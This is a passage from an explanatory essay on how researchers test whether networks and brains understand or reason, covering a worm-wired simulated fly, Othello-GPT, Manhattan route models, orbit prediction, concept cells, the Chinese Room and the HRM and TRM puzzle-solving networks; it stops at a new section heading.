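The worm part contained all 302 neurons: 82 sensory neurons, 140 motor neurons and 80 interneurons. The team set the strength of each connection by the number of synapses in the connectome and its sign by the sending neuron's transmitter, then kept these values fixed. The fly part was a detailed physical model of a fly's body, with 148 sensors that measure the angles of the legs and body and how those angles are changing, and 42 actuators that twist the leg joints.

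Worms have no legs, so nobody knows how a worm's neurons should connect to a fly's legs. Brunton and colleagues connected the 148 sensors to the 82 sensory neurons with random strengths and didn't train these connections either. They trained only the *decoder*, an artificial network that compresses the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers and converts those into commands for the 42 actuators. They used reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries many small variations and keeps the ones that score better. The score depended on how closely the legs followed recordings of real walking flies.

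The result walked realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs. A fly's brain is about 500 times the size of a worm's nervous system, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total.

The decoder can manage this because the worm network gives it plenty to work with. The sensors report the positions of the legs, so the network receives a scrambled version of the fly's posture many times a second, and its neurons rise and fall with each stride. Some of them peak early in the stride and others late. By adding two such waves in the right proportions, the decoder can make a wave that peaks at any moment it likes:

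*A* cos(*ωt*) + *B* sin(*ωt*) = *R* cos(*ωt* − *φ*)

Here *t* is time and *ω* sets the pace of the stride. *A* and *B* determine the size *R* of the new wave and its delay *φ*. To move two legs alternately, for example, the decoder needs one wave and another delayed by half a stride. The real decoder can do more than add waves and can produce more complicated movements, but the principle is the same. Almost any network with varied enough responses would provide suitable waves. Engineers use this in *reservoir computing*, where they leave a random recurrent network untrained and train only the part that reads its activity.

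Brunton and colleagues conclude that the worm's connectome served as a reservoir and that a randomly connected network would have done equally well. They write that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity". They also conclude that an unrealistic connection between a brain model and a body model makes the whole meaningless, even if both models are accurate. They would count a model as an emulation of a brain only if its components keep their biological meaning. In the sphinx, however, a neuron that senses touch in a worm might be receiving the angle of a fly's knee.

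### What the reviewers wanted

The journal eLife published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026, unrevised, together with three reviews. All three reviewers liked the demonstration but wanted more from it. Their comments identify the paper's main weakness, which is that Brunton and colleagues say a random network would do as well as the worm's but never tried one. The first reviewer asked them to replace the connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system, and complained that much of the field lacks such controls.

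Creamer and colleagues ran a control of this kind, and shuffling the wiring ruined their predictions. If shuffling makes no difference to the sphinx, as its builders expect, the two tests would show that Creamer's model depends on the worm's wiring and the sphinx doesn't. The experiment would be easy and would strengthen the paper.

Two reviewers questioned whether the model is as meaningless as the paper claims. Worms crawl by bending their bodies in a regular wave, so their wiring may be good at producing rhythms, and the decoder might be using this property to produce walking, which is also rhythmic. The third reviewer suspected that the result would be harder to repeat with other behaviours, such as navigating by sight. Testing a random network would also help to show whether the worm's wiring matters, because a random network would not have evolved to produce rhythms.

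The third reviewer also asked how the team would have known that the model was useless if they hadn't designed it that way. If they had used a fly's connectome and connected the sensors properly, the walking would have looked just as good. Brunton and colleagues answered that models should make predictions that biologists can test on living animals. This seems right, and the sphinx would fail that test immediately. If silencing one neuron in the model made the simulated fly limp, there would be no animal in which to check the result.

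The first reviewer thought the warning should apply to any model with many adjustable parameters, however it was trained. The reviewer also doubted that adding biological detail will necessarily bring more insight, because nobody knows in advance which quantities are worth measuring or how precisely. This doubt is also a fair challenge to Boyden and Kording's plan.

### Claims about fly brains

The sphinx was a response to publicity. Brunton and colleagues mention that some people call such models brain "emulations" or "uploads", and link to a post on X. The first reviewer identifies the target as Eon Systems, a private company whose representatives had described a simulated fly as "brain uploading". The reviewer says the company released no scientific paper or code and disclosed little about its methods, so Brunton and colleagues had to guess at what they were refuting. Their result shows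 that a video of a fly walking is not enough to support the claim of brain uploading, but it doesn't show how Eon's model works.

The fly is a natural subject for such claims because its maps are new and very good. The first connectome of a complete adult fly brain has about 139,000 neurons. In June 2026, a team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton published a connectome of about 160,000 neurons that also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*). These maps have many of the worm map's limitations. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) notes that the connectome specifies the paths by which neurons can affect each other, but not how strongly they do.

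Some fly models have nevertheless passed tests that the sphinx could not. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* (2025) describes one that simulates taste. When its builders activated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that help extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Silencing those neurons in living flies blocked the movement.

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes 50 models built from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained to detect motion. The models' activity agreed almost entirely with recordings from 26 earlier studies, although they were not trained on those recordings. Models with the true wiring but random values for the cells and synapses still predicted whether a neuron prefers light or dark, but not which direction of motion it prefers. Trained models with only a rough map of which cell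 types connect predicted activity poorly. Accurate predictions therefore required both the detailed wiring and the training, whereas nobody has shown that the sphinx needs the worm's wiring.

Simulations that succeed for well-studied cells may not succeed for the rest. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin at Stanford recorded from many cell types in the fly's visual system and found that predictions based on wiring often got the details wrong. Cells with some of the same connections didn't necessarily respond alike. Clandinin compares the simulations to a pointillist painting that makes sense from a distance, though its individual dots don't. Eve Marder, whose work on crabs led her to question such models early on, points out that the fly maps still lack gap junctions, so the models may be missing many parallel routes.

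## Testing for understanding in a board-game network and in human neurons

The simulated fly that walked with a worm's wiring shows that a system can behave realistically for the wrong reasons. Similarly, right answers don't prove understanding, because they can also come from memory or shortcuts.

People who argue about whether a system understands something often set different requirements. Some require only correct behaviour, including in new cases. Others also require a *usable internal model*, meaning that the system contains information about the subject and uses it to guide its behaviour. Still others require more, such as a grasp of why things happen, or experience. Researchers have tested for the first two requirements in networks that learned a board game, a street map and the orbits of planets, because they know exactly what there is to understand in each.

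### Reading the board in a network that never saw one

Two people play Othello on an 8 × 8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The player then turns the trapped discs over, so a square can change owners many times. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns which square.

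In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, on lists of moves from 20 million Othello games of random legal play. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. In new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that open on square C5, one of the four possible openings, still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

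The team then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% when trained on an untrained network's activations. But linear probes misclassified at least 20%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in a complicated form.

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes work almost perfectly when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, where "mine" refers to the player about to move. Let *m* be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1 and white when *m* × *t* = −1. If the network stores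 *m* and *t*, a linear probe can read either one but can't multiply them to get the disc's color. The earlier linear probes therefore failed because they were trained to detect the wrong quantity, so we should be cautious about drawing conclusions when a probe finds nothing.

Successful probes can also mislead, because you can often guess a square's owner from who played there. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the Othello probes with predictions based only on simple facts about the moves, such as who had played on a square and how long ago, and not on which discs had turned over. It found the strongest evidence for an internal board in the "mine" and "yours" version.

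To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations mid-calculation. They chose one square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. They used the same downhill steps as in training, but changed the activations instead of the weights. They repeated the edit in several successive layers because later layers would otherwise partly restore the old board from unedited activations.

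The network then chose moves that fit the edited board. If that board had eight legal moves, for example, the team took the network's top eight and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves left out. Over 1,000 edits, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the team left the activations alone. Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06. So Othello-GPT has a usable internal model of the board that works even for positions that could never have appeared in training.

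The result doesn't seem limited to one model design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they all learned the layout of the board, with similar internal features.

### Many local rules

A person following a game of Othello updates the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this and must work out the board some other way. It has only eight layers, and the finished board for each move appears in the later ones. When the early layers process the next move, they can use only the early layers' output for previous moves, which doesn't yet contain a finished board.

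In 2024, researchers found evidence that the network uses many local rules. One unit, for example, becomes active if someone has just played on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. The new disc has then probably trapped those two against a disc on D4, so the unit pushes the internal board towards showing all three as belonging to the player who just moved. The rule applies only to those squares, and other units are needed for the same pattern elsewhere. When the rule is wrong, as it sometimes is, later layers correct the error.

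Legal moves seem to depend on similar units. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs in a line make some move legal, and the researchers found 610 units that each detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly. Their best guess was that the network relies on a collection of separate rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also contains one compact procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) has since used decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, to look for such units automatically.

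A person needs only one rule that works everywhere on an Othello board, while the network has hundreds of rules for particular squares. This is a good reason to say that the network doesn't understand the game in the way people do. But it doesn't count against the internal model, which requires only that the network contains the board and uses it, however it worked the board out. If the network has no rule for a rare pattern, it will make mistakes that a person with the general rule wouldn't. The researchers suggested that this might explain its few illegal moves.

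The word "understanding" can also suggest abilities that nobody has tested. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited Othello-GPT as evidence that language models build world models, and cautiously linked this to understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts the claim if "understanding" means only using the representation that the experiments found. It objects to comparisons with clever children because they invite readers to assume that the network could also learn to make new distinctions for itself, even though a system can use one internal model well without being able to build another.

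### Routes through Manhattan

The tests on Othello-GPT checked one move at a time. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show how misleading this can be. Their example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players continue until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

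The team therefore proposed tests that look further ahead. A system that has learned the map should accept the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same place. When the routes lead to different places, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. The team applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with varying traffic, and one from random wandering.

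| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the taxi's location | Treats the same place alike (1 is perfect) | Tells different places apart (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys, but it handled detours poorly. When the team replaced 1% of its chosen turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. Replacing 10% reduced the share to 6%. The network trained on random routes handled detours much better, with 51% of its routes still valid when the team replaced 75% of the turns.

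Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map from the routes this sturdier network produced. The map had streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors to true routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

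On the same tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well, but the version trained on about 110,000 championship games did badly and failed as soon as the team forced unusual moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a network learns only as much of a world's structure as its training data require. Good players and efficient drivers avoid most possible situations, so records of what they do leave out much of that structure.

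### Is the map wrong, or does the network lose its place?

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue that the network trained on random routes is something like a taxi driver who has a perfect map but takes a wrong turn after losing track of where the taxi is. They looked for a map in the network's activations instead of inferring one from its routes.

They found a distinct pattern of activation for each intersection. For 99.6% of the intersections, these patterns identified the taxi's location at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network uses the patterns, they replaced the one for the taxi's real location with the one for another intersection, one turn from the destination. In 200 test scenes, the network then chose the correct turn from the new location 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time when they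 inserted the pattern for a random intersection. The network also represents the direction of the destination. Without this representation, it still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

The weakness is that the network stores thousands of patterns in a small part of the space of possible activations, so they overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true location weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the true location. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so many of these mix-ups are harmless.

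Signals weaken most on long journeys, and the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart in the tests but only 9 in training. The team also re-examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same place. The activations identified the right intersection in every pair, including 94 that had failed the test of treating the same place alike. Those failures came from difficulties later in the journey.

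When the team strengthened the correct location signal after every move, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate on rides with detours rose from 63% to 72%. This supports the explanation, but more than a quarter of those rides still failed, so something else must be going wrong too.

The reply also applies mainly to the network trained on random routes. In the network trained on shortest routes, only 12.7% of intersections met the same standard for reading the location. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion therefore still seems right for that network, which was the best at finding the shortest way. The network trained on random routes has a good map and often uses it, but isn't reliable under unfamiliar conditions. This description is more informative than a yes or no answer to whether it understands the streets of Manhattan.

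### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law explains why the orbits are ellipses, and it also applies to problems that don't involve planets.

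In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that can predict planets' orbits, as Kepler could, has also learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a sequence of planet positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

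The team then trained it a little further to output forces. They reasoned that a system that already relies on Newton's law should need only a few examples to work out the rest. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They also trained it on thousands of simulated solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its output. They did this for five separate sets of solar systems and got five different laws, all wrong. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and didn't depend on the distance to the sun, whereas under the true law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

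As a check, the team gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the forces well, and the search recovered Newton's law every time. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the transformer had to infer the masses from the orbits. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, so the orbit contains very little information about the planet's mass.

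This objection probably doesn't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the team scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass, but the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the search again found a wrong law.

Vafa and colleagues suspect that networks often learn only as much as they need for the next prediction. When they trained a network to output Othello boards, it got many boards wrong, but the wrong boards often had the same legal moves as the true ones. The overlapping patterns in the Manhattan network also group intersections by their legal turns, but that network contains an accurate map as well.

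Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure on orbits to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random code. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it had learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate the distances it needed to calculate forces.

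Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates, with some noise added so the networks learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use and read its activations with linear probes. The figures show how much of the variation in each quantity the probes explained.

| Past positions available | Size and shape of the ellipse | Force |
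|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | about 90% |
| 2 | about 90% | 99.9% |

The network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have done, when it is given a long history of positions, but it represents Newton's force when it is given only two. The ellipse version predicted more accurately, so choosing between them by accuracy would not have favoured the version that represents Newton's force.

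The success with forces is less surprising than it looks. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is roughly

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × (Δ*t*)²

A network that is given only a planet's last two positions needs the right acceleration to predict the next one, and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. The orbits were also simpler than in the earlier study, because the sun's mass was always the same. If the sun's mass had varied, two positions would not have been enough to infer it. The team used probes but made no edits, so they showed that the network represents the force but did not show that it would apply Newton's law to a new problem.

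### Neurons that respond to one person

*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers record individual neurons through electrodes that doctors have placed deep in the brains of patients with epilepsy. Many of the recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

Researchers show a patient a series of pictures and count each neuron's spikes. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* recounts the best-known case, in which a neuron fired in response to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. Other neurons also respond to names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a report of one that fired in response to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written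 and spoken name. Another responded to the actress Halle Berry even when she was masked as Catwoman. Neuroscientists call these neurons *concept cells* because the photographs and names have almost nothing in common as images or sounds.

Many neurons that respond selectively to a picture don't respond to the written name of what it shows. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 neurons responded to exactly one picture, but only 86 of them also responded to the written name.

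A recording session is too short to show that a neuron stands for only one person. Suppose a patient knows 30,000 people and things, and a neuron responds to a random 1% of them, which is 300. The chance that it stays silent for 80 other pictures is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. A neuron that responds to hundreds of things could therefore easily seem to respond to only one. A session can also miss concept cells. The sleep study points out that any of its unresponsive neurons might have turned out to be one if the researchers had shown the right picture.

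The sampling problem also affects the old idea of a "grandmother cell", a single neuron that represents one familiar person. *An extension of the localist representation theory* argues that concept cells are evidence for this idea. But electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of a patient's neurons. If just one neuron in the brain responded to Jennifer Aniston, researchers would almost certainly never have found it. It seems more likely that many neurons respond to her and that each also responds to other things.

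According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, but not to pictures of Aniston with her former husband, Brad Pitt. The Winfrey neuron responded weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. These neurons may reflect associations with a person as much as the person's identity.

Even a neuron that responded only to Aniston would not by itself show that the patient understands who she is. That requires knowing, for example, that she is an actress, that *Friends* was fiction, and that she can't be in two places at once. A neuron that fires when she appears contains none of this knowledge, although it may help the patient recall it. The recordings also can't show whether the neuron's activity affects what the patient says. The questions about Othello-GPT therefore apply to people too,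 but researchers have different evidence for answering them.

| Question | Othello-GPT | A patient with an Aniston neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Is the behaviour correct? | Nearly all its moves are legal | Researchers can ask the patient who she is |
| Can researchers find the information inside? | They can read almost the whole board | They can find a few cells that respond to her |
| Does changing the information change the behaviour? | Usually, in 2,000 test edits | Recording alone can't show this |

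People find out whether the patient understands who Aniston is by asking the patient, and they treat the neuron as a clue to how that understanding works. If a network had a unit that responded to photographs of Aniston and to her name, few people would take this as proof that the network understands who she is. The neuron's and the unit's responses could be identical, so the difference in attitude must come from what people already believe about humans and machines.

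### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that no program could be enough for understanding, however good its answers. He imagined himself, with no knowledge of Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules, which tell him which symbols to write in reply to which others, and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. His argument has four premises:

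1. A computer runs a program by manipulating symbols according to their form, without regard to what they mean.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could follow the same rules by hand and give the same answers.
3. This person would still not understand Chinese.
4. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, this person would understand it.

It follows that running the program isn't enough. The logic is sound, so anyone who disagrees has to reject a premise.

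Defenders of the *systems reply* reject the fourth. The person in the room does the job of a computer's processor, which is only one part of the machine. If anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system, including the rulebook and the notes. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work mentally, and would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

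Defenders of the reply think this moves the problem without solving it. The person could answer a question in Chinese about a story, yet be unable to say in English what the story was about. This suggests that the person's head now contains two systems, and one might understand what the other doesn't. Searle found this absurd, but that isn't an argument against it, and neither side has an experiment that would persuade the other.

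Othello-GPT makes the dispute more concrete. Someone patient enough could do its arithmetic on paper without learning that the numbers had anything to do with a game, and so without understanding Othello. But the figures on the paper would encode the state of the board, and if someone else altered the right ones, the next move would fit the altered board. The whole system would therefore have a usable internal model that the person doesn't know about. This supports one part of the systems reply, that a fact about the person doesn't settle what the whole system contains.

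The same is true of brains. A concept cell responds to chemical signals from other neurons, and nobody thinks the cell itself understands who Jennifer Aniston is. Searle would have agreed, because he held that whole brains understand through their biological powers, which a program can only simulate.

He could also have accepted every result about Othello-GPT. His argument assumes correct behaviour from the start, and he would see an internal model as just more symbols. He argues that understanding requires something beyond both, so his supporters need to say what that is. If they mean a grasp of why things happen, researchers can test for it by checking whether a system applies the same law to a new problem, as Vafa and colleagues did with forces. If they mean experience, or a kind of meaning that no set of rules could supply, researchers can't settle the matter by probing and editing a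 network or by recording from a person's neurons. We believe that other people have it because they are like us and we have it ourselves, and recordings of concept cells have added little to that evidence.

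## Testing for reasoning in puzzle-solving networks and in human brains

A network that solves hard puzzles may do so by working through intermediate results that build on one another, or in some other way. In 2025 a small network did surprisingly well on puzzles meant to test reasoning, and its inventors credited a structure modelled on the brain. When other researchers removed that structure, the network did almost as well.

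### A network with a fast part and a slow part

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI, where ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed blue outline with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. The designers wanted puzzles that are easy for people and hard for computers, but the strongest AI models have since come close to the maximum score on both the original set and a harder one, ARC-AGI-2.

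Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, presented a recurrent network with 27 million parameters, usually called HRM. It has two modules. The slow one is supposed to plan, and the fast one to work out the details. The fast module updates its state several times using

new fast state = *f*(fast state, slow state, puzzle)

and then the slow module updates once:

new slow state = *g*(slow state, fast state)

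After a few such cycles, the network outputs an answer. An outer loop can then send both states back for another round, up to 16 times, so the network can revise its answer.

HRM learned from only about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle. It solved 55% of a set of extremely difficult Sudokus and found the shortest path through 74.5% of a set of large mazes, while an ordinary transformer of the same size solved practically none of either. HRM scored 40.3% on the first ARC-AGI set, about twice the transformer's score.

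Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the brains of mice. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a network's activity varies in:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If activity varies equally in two directions, the ratio is 2. If the amounts are 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction. In the trained HRM, the ratio was 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one. In the mouse cortex, it is also about 2.25 times as high in regions that deal with more abstract information. In an untrained HRM, the two modules had nearly equal ratios, so the difference came from training. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may explain HRM's success but stress that the evidence is only correlational.

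### What happened without the hierarchy

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested this explanation in August 2025. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* begins with HRM's scores on hidden puzzles, which HRM's inventors had never seen. HRM solved 32% of those from the first set and 2% of those from ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize considered 32% impressive for such a small network. The drop from about 41% on the public puzzles was larger than usual, but the public and hidden puzzles may differ in difficulty.

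The team then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, although it used less computation and nobody had tuned it for the task. The two did equally well with only one round of the outer loop. Wang and colleagues' comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the modules, because their transformer lacked both the modules and the mechanism that decides how many rounds to run.

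The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing a second round raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training, and less came from letting the network revise its answer for longer. A network trained with up to 16 rounds beat one trained with a single round by more than 15 points, even when both had only one round to answer.

Training on variants of each puzzle also mattered. Wang and colleagues made about 1,000 versions of each puzzle by rotating it, flipping it or changing its colours. ARC Prize found that 300 versions worked almost as well and 30 came within four points of the best score.

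Another ARC Prize result bears on whether HRM reasons. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives the new grid and an identification label but not the example pairs, so it must have learned during training which rule goes with that label. Its training therefore included the example pairs of the puzzles used to test it, though not their answers. When the team trained it on those pairs alone, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%. HRM seems to store each puzzle's rule in its weights during training and then only has to apply it.

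So HRM can't attempt a grid puzzle until someone has trained it on that puzzle. If reasoning requires handling new problems, any reasoning involved in finding the puzzle's rule belongs to the training process at least as much as to the trained network. Sudokus and mazes test the network itself more fairly, because their rules never change and HRM can attempt new puzzles of either kind without more training.

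### A smaller network that scored higher

In October 2025, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) dropped the hierarchy. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single network with two layers and about 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer *y* and working notes *z*, and uses the same weights to update both. It updates the notes six times, then the answer once, and repeats the cycle.

On the same public puzzles from the first ARC-AGI set, TRM scored 44.6% and HRM scored 40.3%. On ARC-AGI-2, TRM scored 7.8% and HRM scored 5.0%. By comparison, the winner of ARC Prize's 2025 contest scored 24% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). TRM also solved 85.3% of the mazes. A version that replaced attention with a simpler step solved 87.4% of the Sudokus, and Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed that version in several ways.

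| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the notes and the answer | 82.4% |
| Four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| Seven states | 77.6% |
| Attention put back | 74.7% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortcut in training | 56.5% |
| HRM itself | 55.0% |

The shortcut is in how the computer calculates which way to move the weights. An exact calculation traces each weight's effect on the error back through every update of the network's state. HRM traces it only through the final update of each module, which would be justified if the state had already stopped changing. Wang and colleagues had recommended the shortcut partly because a brain could plausibly learn in a similar way. TRM traces the effect through a whole cycle of seven updates, and this change made a bigger difference than any other in the table. At least for Sudoku, a feature borrowed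 from the brain seems to have limited HRM's performance.

The table shows which parts matter in this network on this task. Removing attention improved the Sudoku score by nearly 13 points, but the network without it solved no mazes. Jolicoeur-Martineau doesn't know why running a tiny network many times works better than running a larger one. She suspects that larger networks learn too many peculiarities of the few training examples, but says she has no theory to support this.

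Her reason for having two states is that a network with only one must store its answer and its notes in the same place. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a rival conjecture that the second state helps by giving the network access to earlier steps.

TRM also depends on identification labels to solve the grid puzzles. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports a test that changed the labels but kept the grids and weights the same. TRM solved 40% of the puzzles on its first attempt with the right labels, but it solved none with blank or random labels.

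### Search, refinement or guessing

Wang and colleagues looked at the answers HRM would have given partway through solving a puzzle. In mazes, it seemed to explore several paths at once and then drop the bad ones. In Sudoku, it seemed to try a possibility, reach a dead end and go back. They present these as impressions and say that they don't know what procedure the network follows.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, think that HRM mostly guesses. They gave it Sudokus with only one row or even one cell missing. HRM can solve Sudokus that defeat most people, but it reached and kept the right answer in only about 75% of these easy puzzles. In some of the others it found the answer and then changed it, and in a few with a single blank cell it never found the answer. A solver that applied the rules of Sudoku would not fail this way, because it could complete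 a row of eight digits by adding the missing one.

They also followed the error on individual puzzles from round to round. It usually fell a little, stayed level for many rounds and then dropped abruptly to zero. Averaging over puzzles hides this pattern. Suppose the error drops to zero at round 3 on one puzzle, round 7 on another and round 12 on a third. No puzzle improves gradually, but the average error over thousands of such puzzles falls along a smooth curve.

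During the level stretch, HRM's state often hovers around a false solution. Ren and Liu scored how bad a filled-in grid is by counting repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes. A row with two 5s adds one to the score, a row with three 5s adds two, and a correct grid scores zero. In the case they examined, the score rose slightly on the way from the false solution to the true one before it fell to zero. A process that accepted only improvements would get stuck at the false solution. Ren and Liu add that it would be premature to say HRM works by reducing this score.

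If HRM guesses, letting it make more guesses should help it solve more puzzles. The team gave it nine more versions of each puzzle with the digits swapped, used ten copies of the network saved at different points in training, and took a majority vote among the answers. They also added partly solved puzzles to the training set, which by itself removed the failures on easy puzzles. Together these changes raised the share of hard Sudokus solved from 55% to 96.9%.

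This is good evidence against the idea that HRM steadily improves its answer, but the contrast between guessing and reasoning is too sharp. Wang and colleagues report that even a well-designed logical solver had to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle in this set. Programs that search by strict logic also often benefit from restarting in a different place. A guess can be part of reasoning if the solver works out its consequences and rejects the guess when they conflict. Nobody has shown whether HRM does this or drifts until it reaches a correct grid.

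In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) prefer to call the process "constraint-aware iterative refinement". They found that the slow state carries the developing Sudoku solution. Erasing this state in every round cut the share of correct cells by 19 percentage points, and freezing it after the first round lowered that share by 9. Freezing the fast state had almost no effect. These results are averages over many puzzles, so they don't rule out sudden jumps on individual puzzles.

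In mazes, the two modules did different things. Replacing the fast state with one from another maze ruined about half of the valid paths from the fifth round on, while replacing the slow state made little difference until the last round. So the fast state carried the developing path, which doesn't fit the description of the slow module as the planner and the fast one as its assistant. Rodrigues and Kang also trained a transformer that repeatedly updates a single state, and it solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) had also tested other designs in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, and Ren and Liu cite them as finding that the hierarchy adds little.

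It is unclear whether HRM uses the rules of Sudoku. Probes could tell from its states whether a cell broke a rule with about 88% accuracy, but that figure is hard to judge because a probe that always output "no" would also do well if few cells broke a rule. In a more important test, removing the information that the probes had found did no more harm than removing random directions from the state. Removing 50 of the most active features found by a sparse autoencoder also did no more harm than removing 50 random ones. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, editing the board that a probe had found changed the network's moves. HRM may store the rules in a form that these tools miss, or it may compute which cells break a rule but make little use of the result.

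*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) points out that a wrong answer from such a network may mean that it has failed or only that it needs more time. In one model, the cumulative share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% with more time.

### A transformer that climbs trees

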